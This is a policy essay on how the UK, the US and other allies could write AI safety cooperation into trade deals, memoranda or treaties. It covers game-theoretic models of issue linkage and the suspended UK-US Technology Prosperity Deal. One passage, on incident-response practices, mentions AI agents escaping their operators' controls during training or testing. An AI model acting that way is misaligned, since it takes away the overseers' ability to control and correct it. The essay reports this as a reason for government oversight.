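# Trade deals, standalone agreements and defence pacts as vehicles for AI safety cooperation between allies

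## What allies want to share, and the kinds of agreement available

In AI safety cooperation, allied governments work together to find out what advanced AI models can do, warn one another about dangerous ones, and agree on how developers should test and guard them. Most of this cooperation concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few private companies build. Governments can write commitments about these models into trade and economic deals, agreements that deal only with AI, or the defence and intelligence arrangements that some of them have maintained since the 1940s. A vehicle is any agreement or arrangement that contains such a commitment, whatever its legal form.

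Allies have a practical interest in cooperating on AI safety. By December 2026, separate AI-assisted cyberattacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Two government testing bodies matter most. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Ministers said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its American counterpart began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025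 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more weight on the commercial potential of AI, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its main agreements with developers use the older name, CAISI.

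### What each commitment demands

Allies want commitments on seven things: pre-deployment testing, joint evaluations, exchange of findings on dangerous capabilities, incident reports, common standards, staff exchange, and protection of model weights. These commitments place different demands on an agreement. Some need secrecy, some need legal power over companies, and some need terms that officials can rewrite in weeks. Nearly all need money for people and computing.

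In pre-deployment testing, a government body evaluates a model before the developer releases it. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model in that state is both a commercial secret and a possible weapon, so the vehicle has to provide for secrecy. Legal authority is a harder problem because CAISI's agreements are voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AISI also has no power to compel a company to share a model. A government that promises another early access is therefore promising what a private company will do. The company's home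 government can also block access, as happened in autumn 2026, when AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days.

A "pre-deployment" commitment that takes effect only at release would also miss any earlier use of a model inside the company. Companies increasingly run their strongest models inside their own laboratories for months before release, and may never release some of them. AISI's leaders raised this practice in a letter to the prime minister at the end of November 2026, according to Inc. Russia, a Russian business outlet.

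In a joint evaluation, two institutes test the same model together, as the American and British institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before its deployment. The company must accept two testers, and the testers must be free to share their methods and results with each other. Common software makes this easier, and several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework. Staff exchanges also help institutes work together, and the American and British governments said in their April 2024 memorandum that their institutes would explore them. Such exchanges need salaries and security clearances but very little legal groundwork.

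Sharing findings is more delicate. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulation of a company's network with no human defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, without human help, to solve a test that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The headline result can be shared with anyone, but the details of how a model broke in would help an attacker about as much as an ally's defenders. In Washington such work already involves the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of more than ten agencies whose founding members included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A foreign partner that wants the details is asking for access close to what those agencies have. The five-hour result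 also matters for drafting, because an agreement that named particular tests or thresholds would have gone out of date on the first day the test was used.

British ministers have promised this kind of exchange in general terms. A February 2025 statement committed AISI to sharing its research with "our allies" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), but this is a policy that a later minister can change.

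The American government can share incident reports with allies only if it collects them, and its guidance on reporting is voluntary. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that in October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. One of the ten is notifying the government. A month later, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the sharing of incident information as future work. An agreement to share incident reports would need a secure channel that works within hours, some duty on companies to report, and permission to pass a company's confidential information abroad.

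Common standards need hardly any secrecy and benefit from wide membership. In April 2026 the British government said it would publish best practice on evaluating models at the July meeting of the national institutes, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Officials have to be able to revise such guidance often, which is a reason not to fix it in a treaty. Agreement may also be difficult because CAISI's official tasks include working "to ensure US dominance of international AI standards", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and a partner may not want standards on those terms.

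Protection of model weights is the most expensive of the seven. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 allow for testing in classified environments, which is one form of protection. Extending it to a foreign institute requires secure buildings, vetted staff, criminal penalties for leaks and probably export licences. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, perform on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If that pattern holds, secrecy will keep any one model's level of cyber ability from becoming widely available for only a matter of months. An agreement that takes two years to negotiate can still protect weights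 in general, but it will come too late for any model that existed when talks began.

### Who has the models, and what the others can offer

Most frontier models are American, and five large US cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters. So the United States and its allies do not enter these agreements as equals. The allies mainly need access, and they have to offer something in return.

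Skill in testing AI models is the most obvious thing for Britain to offer. AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to NDTV Profit. Its American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). American officials therefore have some reason to want British test results on models built in their own country.

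Allies can also offer intelligence. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence ministry's laboratory, which have information about hostile states and weapons that AI companies lack. Allies also have markets that American firms want to sell to, and a few have inputs that those firms cannot do without. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

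Some of these offers will last longer than others. Testing skill depends on the access it is meant to secure, since an institute that stops seeing new models will soon be practising on old ones. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted, and want it to build up other work, such as supporting British testing firms and research on verification. Market power, an ally's main source of leverage, lasts longer, but to use it an ally has to regulate or threaten to. CAISI, the agency an ally would approach for cooperation on testing, has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

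British ministers seem aware of how exposed the country is. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said after access returned in October 2026 that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had talked in April about working with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, while insisting that this would not weaken ties with Washington. Middle powers can pool testers and money but cannot supply one another with the American models.

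### The legal forms

An Article II treaty is an international agreement approved by two thirds of the Senate, as Article II of the US Constitution requires. An executive agreement also binds the United States, but the president makes it without that vote, either with the approval of both houses of Congress or alone. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of what governments intend to do, normally without legal force. A political declaration is a public statement of shared aims, typically from a summit, and seldom gives any official a task. Even close allies can decline to sign one, as Britain did at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Britain complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

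| Form | Who makes it in the US | Who makes it in the UK | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president, with two thirds of the Senate | Ministers, normally after 21 sitting days before Parliament | In practice the president; in the UK, ministers, unless leaving would change domestic law |
| Executive agreement | The president, alone or with both houses of Congress | As for a treaty: British law has no separate category | The president, though lawyers dispute this where Congress gave its approval |
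| MOU | The president, a department or an agency | Ministers or officials | Either side, at any time |
| Political declaration | The president or a senior official | The prime minister or another minister | Any signatory, by ceasing to act on it |

In both countries the executive leads. The US Constitution gives it primary responsibility for international agreements, according to Mulligan's guide for Congress, *International Law and Agreements* (2018), and only treaties need the Senate's consent. The Constitution has no rule for ending a treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority. When senators challenged President Carter in 1979 over ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether he had that authority.

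British ministers sign and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative, Crown powers that they exercise without Parliament's direct assent. The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires them to lay a treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the Commons votes against ratification, ministers may publish their reasons and start a new 21-day period. The Commons may then object again, so in theory it can block a treaty indefinitely. If only the Lords object, ministers can go ahead after making a statement. In exceptional cases, a minister may ratify a treaty without laying it before Parliament. According to The Spectator Australia, the Commons has never successfully used its power to delay a treaty.

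Parliament has even less control over leaving a treaty than over joining one. The Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, told a parliamentary inquiry that Parliament should have a similar role in both. The main existing limit on ministers comes from the courts. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before they could give notice to leave the European Union, because leaving would change domestic law. An agreement on testing AI models might well not change domestic law, in which case ministers could end it without Parliament's approval.

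An MOU avoids all of this, because ministers need not lay it before Parliament. In a Lords debate on treaty scrutiny, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, a speaker complained that scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that governments can often choose the form. AI safety officials can sign an MOU in weeks and amend it by letter, but their successors can drop it just as easily, without explaining the decision to anyone.

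Making an agreement binding changes less than the word suggests. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty, or an executive agreement that it approved. The United States would then be in breach of its duty to the other party, so American courts try hard to read the statute and the agreement as consistent, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* sets out. A partner therefore gains a legitimate complaint and usually a notice period, and the side that breaks its word suffers some damage to its reputation, but the partner cannot force it to perform. American courts also apply an international agreement as law only if it is "self-executing", meaning that it takes effect without further legislation, or if Congress has passed an act to implement it.

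Suppose the United States promised in a treaty to give AISI every new frontier model a month before release. The duty would fall on the American government, and OpenAI and Anthropic would owe AISI nothing new unless Congress legislated or the treaty were self-executing on that point, which seems unlikely. The American testing body also lacked a firm legal basis in mid-2026, when a House committee had only just advanced a bill to put it into statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A binding promise between governments can depend on voluntary arrangements in both countries, and it is then no more reliable than those arrangements.

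### Four questions for every vehicle

Legal form alone does not show whether a vehicle will work, so it helps to put the same four questions to each one.

How a commitment gets into an agreement depends on who negotiates. Trade officials bargain over tariffs and market access and may know little about model testing. The AI safety institutes have that expertise but no tariffs to offer.

An agreement may operate once it is signed, or it may also need ratification, a budget, or a company's consent. Some agreements contain a clause that lets them operate only if something else happens, such as progress in trade talks. The UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal, which Washington suspended in December 2025, shows why such clauses should be read closely.

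The table lists who can formally stop cooperation, but for AI, others can stop it too. A developer can decline to hand over a model, and a White House official can ask it to decline, without anyone ending an agreement.

When political conditions worsen, cooperation under an agreement can stop even though the text stays in force for years. Cooperation can also outlast the terms on which it began, as it has in the American institute's arrangements with developers. These began under Biden, and the Trump administration renegotiated them to fit its own directives and renamed the institute twice, but in May 2026 the institute was still testing models before release.

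## Why tying safety to trade can strengthen a promise or weaken it

Governments that put AI safety into a trade deal are using issue linkage, which means making cooperation on one subject depend on cooperation on another. During negotiations, one side may offer lower tariffs so that the other will accept a safety commitment. After signing, one side may threaten to withdraw trade benefits if the other stops sharing test results. A deal can have the first link without the second, because ministers can negotiate tariffs and model testing together without making trade benefits depend on continued testing.

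### How a tie can hold up a weak promise

No court can force a government to keep a promise of this kind, so economists ask when keeping it would be in the government's own interest. They usually model this as a repeated game, in which two governments face the same choice every year and each sees what the other did the year before. A government that keeps its word receives a benefit c each year. If it breaks its word, it gains d once, but the other side then stops cooperating for good, and the government loses c in every later year.

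Future benefits count for less than present ones. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to next year's benefit compared with this year's. A benefit two years away then has the weight δ², and so on. The future that a government gives up by cheating is worth δc + δ²c + δ³c and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ)·c. So it keeps the promise if

δ/(1−δ)·c ≥ d.

*Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) uses a condition of this form. Its δ combines a government's patience with the probability that the two sides will still be dealing with each other a year later, so even a patient government can have a low δ if it expects its partner to lose the next election.

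Suppose δ is 0.8, a number invented for illustration. Then δ/(1−δ) is 4, so the future is worth four times the yearly benefit.

| Promise | Yearly benefit (c) | Value of the future (4c) | Gain from breaking it (d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 5 | 20 | 8 | Kept |
| Safety alone | 1 | 4 | 7 | Broken |
| Trade and safety linked | 6 | 24 | 15 | Both kept |

A country might gain 7 from breaking the safety promise by hiding a finding that would embarrass a national AI company, or by keeping a newly found software flaw for its own spies. The yearly benefit of 1 from keeping the promise is too small to outweigh that gain. If the governments link the two promises, a country that cheats on safety loses trade as well. It would then have no reason to keep the trade promise, so it would cheat on both, which is why the bottom row has a gain of 15. The trade promise had 12 to spare and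 the safety promise was 3 short, so the linked pair holds with 9 to spare.

Whether the promises hold depends on δ. A trade promise alone holds when δ is above about 0.62, a linked pair when it is above about 0.71, and a safety promise alone when it is above 0.875. If an election lowered δ from 0.8 to 0.7, the future value of the linked pair would fall to 14, below the gain of 15 from breaking both promises. Both would then fail, although the trade promise would have survived by itself. Governments that expected this could end the link or promise less, but they would have to agree on the change during a political crisis.

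The condition must also hold for each government separately. Limão assumes two identical countries, but Britain and the United States differ. Britain accounts for a modest share of American trade, so the threat of losing it may matter little to Washington, while the same threat from Washington would matter a great deal to Britain. Punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. Washington would know that if a British government suspended trade benefits because some test reports had stopped coming, it would be hurting its own exporters over a matter few voters had heard of.

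### Whether the tie adds strength or only moves it

In the table, linkage strengthens the safety promise without weakening the trade promise, but only because each promise is all or nothing. In Limão's model, governments choose how far to cooperate, and linkage often has a downside. He studies two countries that set tariffs and tax polluting production. With linkage, a country that cheats on one policy can be punished on both, rather than on that policy alone.

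Limão shows that linkage never reduces the set of deals that the two governments can sustain. But if the two policies are unrelated (his example is car tariffs and whaling rules), linkage can only move enforcement from one to the other. Suppose that free trade is easy to sustain and high pollution taxes are not. Raising tariffs slightly above zero does almost no economic harm, but it reduces what a country could gain by cheating on trade. The two governments can then use the spare enforcement to support higher pollution taxes. The environment benefits, but consumers pay more for imports.

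Linkage strengthens both policies only when a country gains less from cheating on both together than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each separately. For example, a country that raises its car tariff will produce more cars at home, and so more pollution, which makes cutting the pollution tax less attractive. In Limão's model, this happens only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care about it a good deal, and industries that compete with imports are not too powerful.

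Most trade concessions are unrelated to AI testing. A lower steel tariff, for example, does not change what AISI learns from a model. Linking the two can therefore shift enforcement power from trade to safety, but it cannot increase the total. It can also shift that power from safety to trade, because in Limão's result linkage reduces cooperation on the policy that was easier to enforce. If two institutes already test models together because both find it useful, linking that work to a trade relationship prone to disputes may lead governments to accept less testing in return for better behaviour on tariffs.

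Trade in AI services is more closely related to AI safety, but linking the two would probably weaken the promises. A government that shut foreign models out of its market would have less reason to test them, so breaking both promises together could bring more than the sum of the two separate gains. If it brought 25 in the example instead of 15, the linked pair would fail, because future cooperation is worth only 24. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* similarly concludes that when success in one subject makes success in the other more valuable, linkage makes cooperation harder, and governments can do better by delegating each subject to a separate, independent national agency. AISI and CAISI are separate agencies, though neither is independent of ministers.

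### When a trade dispute ends the safety work

Cooperation can end because a government finds it profitable to cheat, but it also ends for reasons unrelated to its merits, as when Washington suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025. *Linkage Politics* extends the repeated game to domestic politics and shows that a defection in a domestic game can end international cooperation, and vice versa. For example, a tariff dispute between a president and Congress could end an exchange of test results.

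Tying safety cooperation to trade can weaken it if the cooperation would have lasted without that support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that trade relations have a 15% chance of rupture each year and safety cooperation has a 5% chance. On its own, safety cooperation has a 77% chance of lasting five years (0.95⁵). If a rupture in either ends both, its chance of surviving each year is about 81% (0.85 × 0.95), and its chance of lasting five years falls to 34%.

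The second figure rests on two assumptions. One is independence, meaning that a trade rupture does not change the chance of a safety rupture in the same year. The other is full suspension, meaning that every trade rupture stops all the safety work. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Arrangement | Chance that safety cooperation lasts five years |
|---|---|
| Separate from trade | 77% |
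| Linked, with independence and full suspension | 34% |
| Linked, but the two kinds of rupture never come in the same year | 33% |
| Linked, but every safety rupture comes in a year when trade also ruptures | 44% |
| Linked and independent, but only one trade rupture in three stops the safety work | 60% |

Assuming that the two kinds of trouble are independent makes fairly little difference. The same leaders often cause both, which moves the answer towards 44%, still far below 77%. The assumption of full suspension matters more, and negotiators have some control over it. They can write the agreement so that a trade dispute suspends the tariff cuts but not the testing.

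These sums also treat every rupture as permanent, but governments often repair them. If a trade rupture came every six or seven years and stopped the safety work for six months each time, the work would be suspended for only about 7% of the total time. But if a gap of even a few weeks falls just before a model's release, the ally may not get to test that model beforehand.

The tie may itself make ruptures less likely, since both sides have more to lose. But even if it removed every cause of failure on the safety side, safety cooperation would still end whenever trade did, so its chance of lasting five years would be 44%, the same as trade's. To match the 77% chance that safety cooperation had by itself, the tie would also have to cut the yearly risk of a trade rupture from 15% to 5%. A government should therefore link a safety promise only to something more dependable than the promise already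 is. A trade relationship with a 15% yearly risk of rupture is worth linking to a promise that would otherwise collapse in its first year, but not to a working exchange between two institutes.

### Evidence from alliances and human rights clauses

There are too few AI agreements to test how tying safety to trade affects them, so the evidence comes from older subjects. The best evidence on reaching agreement concerns military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) combines records of European alliance negotiations that failed between 1860 and 1945 with a database of alliances that governments did sign. Earlier research had mostly looked at signed treaties, which cannot show whether an offer helped to get the signature. Poast used matching to compare negotiations where one side offered trade concessions with otherwise similar negotiations where nobody did. The related dissertation,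 *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, found that economic offers raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

That effect is very large, and probably somewhat overestimated. Failed talks are less well documented than successful ones, so historians may have missed some trade offers that achieved nothing. The effect also depends on how much the other side wants the trade. Offers made between 1815 and 1859, when trade concessions were worth less to governments, did not help, although this finding rests on few negotiations.

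*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines whether governments keep alliance promises that are tied to trade. It focuses on buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently have been. These states are a hard test because an invasion is likely and an ally has strong reasons to back out. According to the dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than buffer states in other alliances, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically. However, governments may have offered trade provisions mainly to the buffer states they already intended to defend.

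In these treaties, trade supported a security promise. Long and Leeds (2006), in *Trading for Security*, studied the reverse, whether security ties help trade. They found that in Europe before the Second World War, allies whose treaties promised economic cooperation traded more with one another than with other countries, while allies without such provisions traded no more than countries that were not allies. Researchers had long believed that allies in general trade more with one another. Britain and the United States therefore should not expect their military friendship to produce AI safety cooperation unless the commitment is written down. But writing it down may not cause the cooperation, since governments that intend to trade are more likely to put trade in the treaty.

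Evidence on what happens after signing comes from research on human rights clauses in trade agreements. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton studied 177 countries between 1972 and 2002. She distinguished hard clauses, which let one side withdraw benefits if the other violates rights, from soft clauses, which mention rights but attach no consequence to violating them. She measured repression on a five-point scale based on Amnesty International's yearly reports, and controlled for each country's wealth, trade, foreign investment, population density and political system.

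Countries under hard clauses became less repressive more often, while neither soft clauses nor ordinary human rights treaties had a statistically significant effect. The improvement was modest. For a country at the second-worst level of repression, a hard clause raised the chance of improving by the next year by about 6 percentage points and lowered the chance of sliding to the worst level by about 2.

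Hafner-Burton's contrast between hard and soft clauses is less secure than it first appears. In her main model, the estimated effect of soft clauses is almost the same size as that of hard ones (−0.265 against −0.255), but its margin of error is wider, so only the effect of hard clauses is statistically significant. Hard clauses do have a somewhat stronger effect on two other measures of repression. She also found that repressive governments were about as likely as others to join agreements with hard clauses, which counts against the idea that only reformers sign. However, later comparisons of members with closely matched non-members, using data up to 2009, suggest that trade agreements have little effect on human rights.

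Her cases show more clearly how a hard clause works. In the mid-1990s the European Community withheld reconstruction money from Rwanda after its army killed refugees while clearing a camp, and released it after the government agreed to prosecute those responsible. France kept sending aid to Rwanda during the suspension, which weakened the pressure. Pakistan introduced a law against child labour while the European Commission was considering an import ban, which it never imposed. But Zimbabwe chose to give up the benefits, and the countries with leverage over China and Russia lacked the will to use it.

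In nearly all these cases, a rich economy pressed a much poorer country that wanted access to its market. If Britain linked trade to American cooperation on AI safety, it would be trying to press a larger economy that also has the models. The United States could use such a clause against Britain far more easily than Britain could use it against the United States, and might use it to get looser rules on American AI companies. The findings apply better to a bargain between countries of similar size, such as Britain and Canada, or to one in which the European Union offers access to its market.

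They also carry over badly because a partner can't detect cheating on AI safety as easily. Everyone notices when an ally fails to send troops, and Amnesty publishes its findings on repression. If an AI institute withholds the most worrying part of a test report, its partner may not find out for years. In the earlier example, suppose a government can hide its cheating on safety for one extra year, gaining 7 for each year it goes undetected. Its best plan is to cheat on safety now, and on both subjects next year just before the punishment begins. It then gains 7 + 0.8 × 15, or 19, and gives up a future now worth 19.2, so the linked promises barely hold. With two extra years of secrecy, the gain is 22.2, the loss is 15.4, and both promises fail. A trade link is therefore better suited to joint evaluations, where the partner is in the room, than to a general promise to share findings.

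### What a package does to the negotiation

Trade talks get the attention of presidents and prime ministers, which model testing seldom does. An office as small as CAISI can wait a long time for a minister's signature, but including its work in a trade package gives it a deadline and the support of senior officials who want the package finished. However, that attention is strongest at the signing. Testing continues for years afterwards, when ministers will look at the package again mainly because something in it has gone wrong.

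Including a safety commitment in a trade deal can also win it supporters it would not have had on its own. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, one of the hardest subjects to liberalise. She argues that linkage helps governments overcome resistance at home by raising the stakes. Carmakers or banks that want a trade deal might lobby for the whole package, including a testing commitment that AI companies dislike. Congress passed NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, after the Clinton administration added side agreements on labour and the environment. Lee's *Electoral logics of trade coalitions* treats NAFTA as an example of both the potential and the limitations of linkage, since strong opposition remained. A safety commitment could also add opponents to a trade deal that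 would otherwise have passed.

When safety is part of a trade negotiation, it competes with everything else the two sides want. In 1999, after Mauritania's human rights record had improved, President Clinton announced that he intended to grant the country trade benefits in the United States. But ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* points out that Mauritania had also recognised Israel and broken off relations with Iraq. Human rights were one consideration among several, and a country with other things to offer might not need to do so well on them. Trade negotiators could treat AI testing the same way, giving up a month of early access to models in return for a better quota on beef, and safety officials might not be in the room. A partner can also ask a government to weaken its domestic AI regulation in return for lower tariffs. It can do that without a safety chapter,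 but a chapter on AI gives it an obvious place to ask.

A trade deal also limits who can take part. France and Germany, two of the middle powers that Britain hopes to work with, cannot negotiate their own tariffs because the European Union does it for them. A safety commitment inside a trade agreement would have to go through Brussels, even if only a few dozen testers in London and Paris needed to cooperate. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) models countries that trade and also pollute one another, and finds that requiring agreements to cover both subjects sometimes helps wider cooperation and sometimes hinders it. For AI, excluding countries seems more likely to hurt. Governments can easily keep tariff cuts from outsiders, but a warning about a dangerous model is worth more when every country that uses the model receives it.

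Finally, the trade talks may fail. *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?* (Konken and Lee, 2020) compiles a record of failed American and Canadian negotiations and finds that half of the trade-agreement talks those countries began failed. If the safety commitment exists only as a chapter of the trade agreement, it fails with the rest, even if nobody objected to it. Negotiators can avoid this by agreeing the safety text early and signing it separately while the trade talks continue. They would give up some of the leverage that Poast found in alliance negotiations, because a side that already has its safety agreement has less reason to compromise on tariffs.

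## Non-binding economic partnerships and the suspended UK-US deal

An economic partnership is a non-binding arrangement on technology, investment or supply chains, usually tied to trade talks. Leaders can sign one during a state visit without approval from their legislatures. Britain and the United States signed their Technology Prosperity Deal this way on 18 September 2025. It includes a commitment on AI safety, but Washington suspended the deal after three months.

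The Technology Prosperity Deal builds on the Economic Prosperity Deal, which the two governments reached on 8 May 2025, after President Trump had threatened much of the world with high tariffs. *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by the business lobby BritishAmerican Business, sets out the earlier deal's terms. The US kept a 10% tariff on most British goods, on top of existing duties, but lowered the rates it had announced for British cars and aerospace products. The deal also expanded market access for farm products, and the governments said they intended to work together on digital trade. The Economic Prosperity Deal isn't legally binding either, and it left much for later talks.

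### The paragraph on the two institutes

The technology deal covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum technology. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* sets out the terms agreed with the British government. The partnership between AISI and CAISI is the last of eight areas of work listed under AI. The two bodies are to pursue "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They would work towards best practice in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improve understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff.

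This paragraph clearly covers two of the seven commitments that allies want, common standards and staff exchange. The phrase "improving understanding" could mean testing a model together or only reading each other's papers. The governments did not mention pre-deployment testing, incident reports or sharing findings on dangerous capabilities. They came closest to protecting model weights in a line about exploring work on secure AI infrastructure and in a separate passage on sharing information about threats to research.

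The nuclear passages are far more specific. They set targets for reviewing reactor designs within two years, licensing sites within one, and ending all reliance on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028. The governments were therefore able to set deadlines in a non-binding deal, and could also have set a target such as a number of joint model evaluations each year. One likely reason they did not is that governments license reactors themselves, whereas access to models depends on companies.

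American officials also wanted to redirect the institutes' work. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* describes a deal that "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The AI list also includes "pro-innovation" policy and the promotion of AI exports. The word "safety" appears in the nuclear passage but not in the AI one.

### How part III ties the deal to trade

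Under part III, the memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal. This condition is loose because the governments did not define substantive progress, set a date for judging it or name anyone to judge it. "Alongside" could mean that technology work starts after some progress on trade, or that the two should advance at the same pace.

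"Becomes operative" also describes a beginning, so on a narrow reading a later stall in trade talks would not stop the deal once it had started, and a government that wanted to stop would have to withdraw. The American government evidently treated the condition as one that had to keep being met. No court could decide between these readings, because the memorandum creates no legal obligations.

Part III also lets either government discontinue the memorandum by giving written notice. The two sides then agree on an end date, and if they cannot, the deal should end 180 days after the notice. If Washington had given notice in mid-December 2025, the default end date would have been in mid-June 2026. By suspending the deal instead, Washington could stop work at once and restart it later without a new signature.

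Even a notice period would have guaranteed Britain little, because the memorandum commits neither government to spend money. CAISI would have to pay for any staff exchange from its small existing budget.

In one line of part III, the governments state that they do not intend the memorandum to alter any existing agreement between them. That does protect the institutes, because the governments' 2024 memorandum on AI safety could continue whatever happened to this one.

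Under Part IV, which covers supervision, the governments planned to convene a ministerial working group within six months and to hold formal talks on progress within twelve months and every year after that. Both periods start when the memorandum becomes operative, a date the condition clause leaves open, so neither meeting is late if Washington says the deal is not yet operating. Counted from the signing instead, the working group was due by March 2026 and the first annual talks by September 2026.

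### From the suspension to a partial restart

In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, announced on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" on trade before the deal could resume. According to TRT World, Peter Kyle, the British business and trade secretary, had held trade talks in Washington the week before. A British spokesperson said that at those talks both sides had celebrated a recent agreement on pharmaceuticals and agreed to continue negotiating the next year.

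British ministers could reasonably have called the pharmaceutical agreement substantive progress. The US government did not think it was enough, and part III gave Britain no way to contest that judgement. The spokesperson said Britain looked forward to resuming work as quickly as possible.

News reports gave several reasons for the suspension. TRT World, citing the Financial Times, reported American frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods. ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* added the digital services tax, a 2% levy on large technology companies that raises about £800 million a year. It also listed the Online Safety Act, which requires companies to protect users from harmful content, and trade barriers in cars, pharmaceuticals and steel. None of these complaints concerned the testing of AI models, and the institutes' paragraph was at risk only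 because it was in the same document as the rest of the deal.

On 25 February 2026, about ten weeks after the suspension, the Financial Times reported a narrow restart, in which senior officials had begun to discuss civil nuclear technology and a joint summit on fusion. CNA carried the story with a note that Reuters could not immediately verify it, and its account did not mention any work on AI. Talks on nuclear power may have been easier to restart because the subject has little to do with the dispute over digital rules.

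On 5 June Kyle recommended the deal as a model for Europe, suggesting that Britain and the European Union explore a similar partnership (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). A month later the think tank Chatham House called the deal "reportedly, on ice" in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible if nuclear talks had resumed and most other work had not.

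The deal depends on trade talks that cover many subjects. In July, for example, the technology industry lobby CCIA asked for simpler customs treatment of low-value parcels and used goods in its *Written Evidence UK trade with the US* (2026). Washington could cite a lack of progress on any of these subjects as a reason to keep the technology deal suspended.

In the summer of 2026 the American government made a much larger threat of 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and told Britain in August that this was "not a bluff", according to Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*. The government of Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister that summer, was willing to discuss the tax. In early September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, complained that Britain's alignment with the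 European Union was making it harder to expand the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026).

On 27 October 2026 the deal was tentatively back under negotiation but only partly revived, as Kirkwood wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). Talks on the digital services tax and online safety remained stalled. Technology companies had announced £31 billion of investment alongside the original deal, but by 27 October some of the pledges linked to the deal had fallen through.

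A month later, Britain moved further from the American position on food. At a summit on 20 November, it agreed to follow the European Union's food and drink rules as they change, according to The News International's *EU–UK Summit*. The agreement removes routine border checks on most animal and plant goods traded with Europe and makes it harder for Britain to admit American food that does not meet European standards.

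The technology deal could still be revived despite this. The governments never defined the progress they required, which made the deal easy to suspend but also makes it easy to restart, since Washington could accept progress on something else.

The suspension itself seems to have won Washington few concessions. By late October Britain still had its digital tax and Online Safety Act. The reports that Britain was willing to discuss the tax came in August 2026, after Washington threatened 100% tariffs, which would have cost Britain far more than losing the technology partnership.

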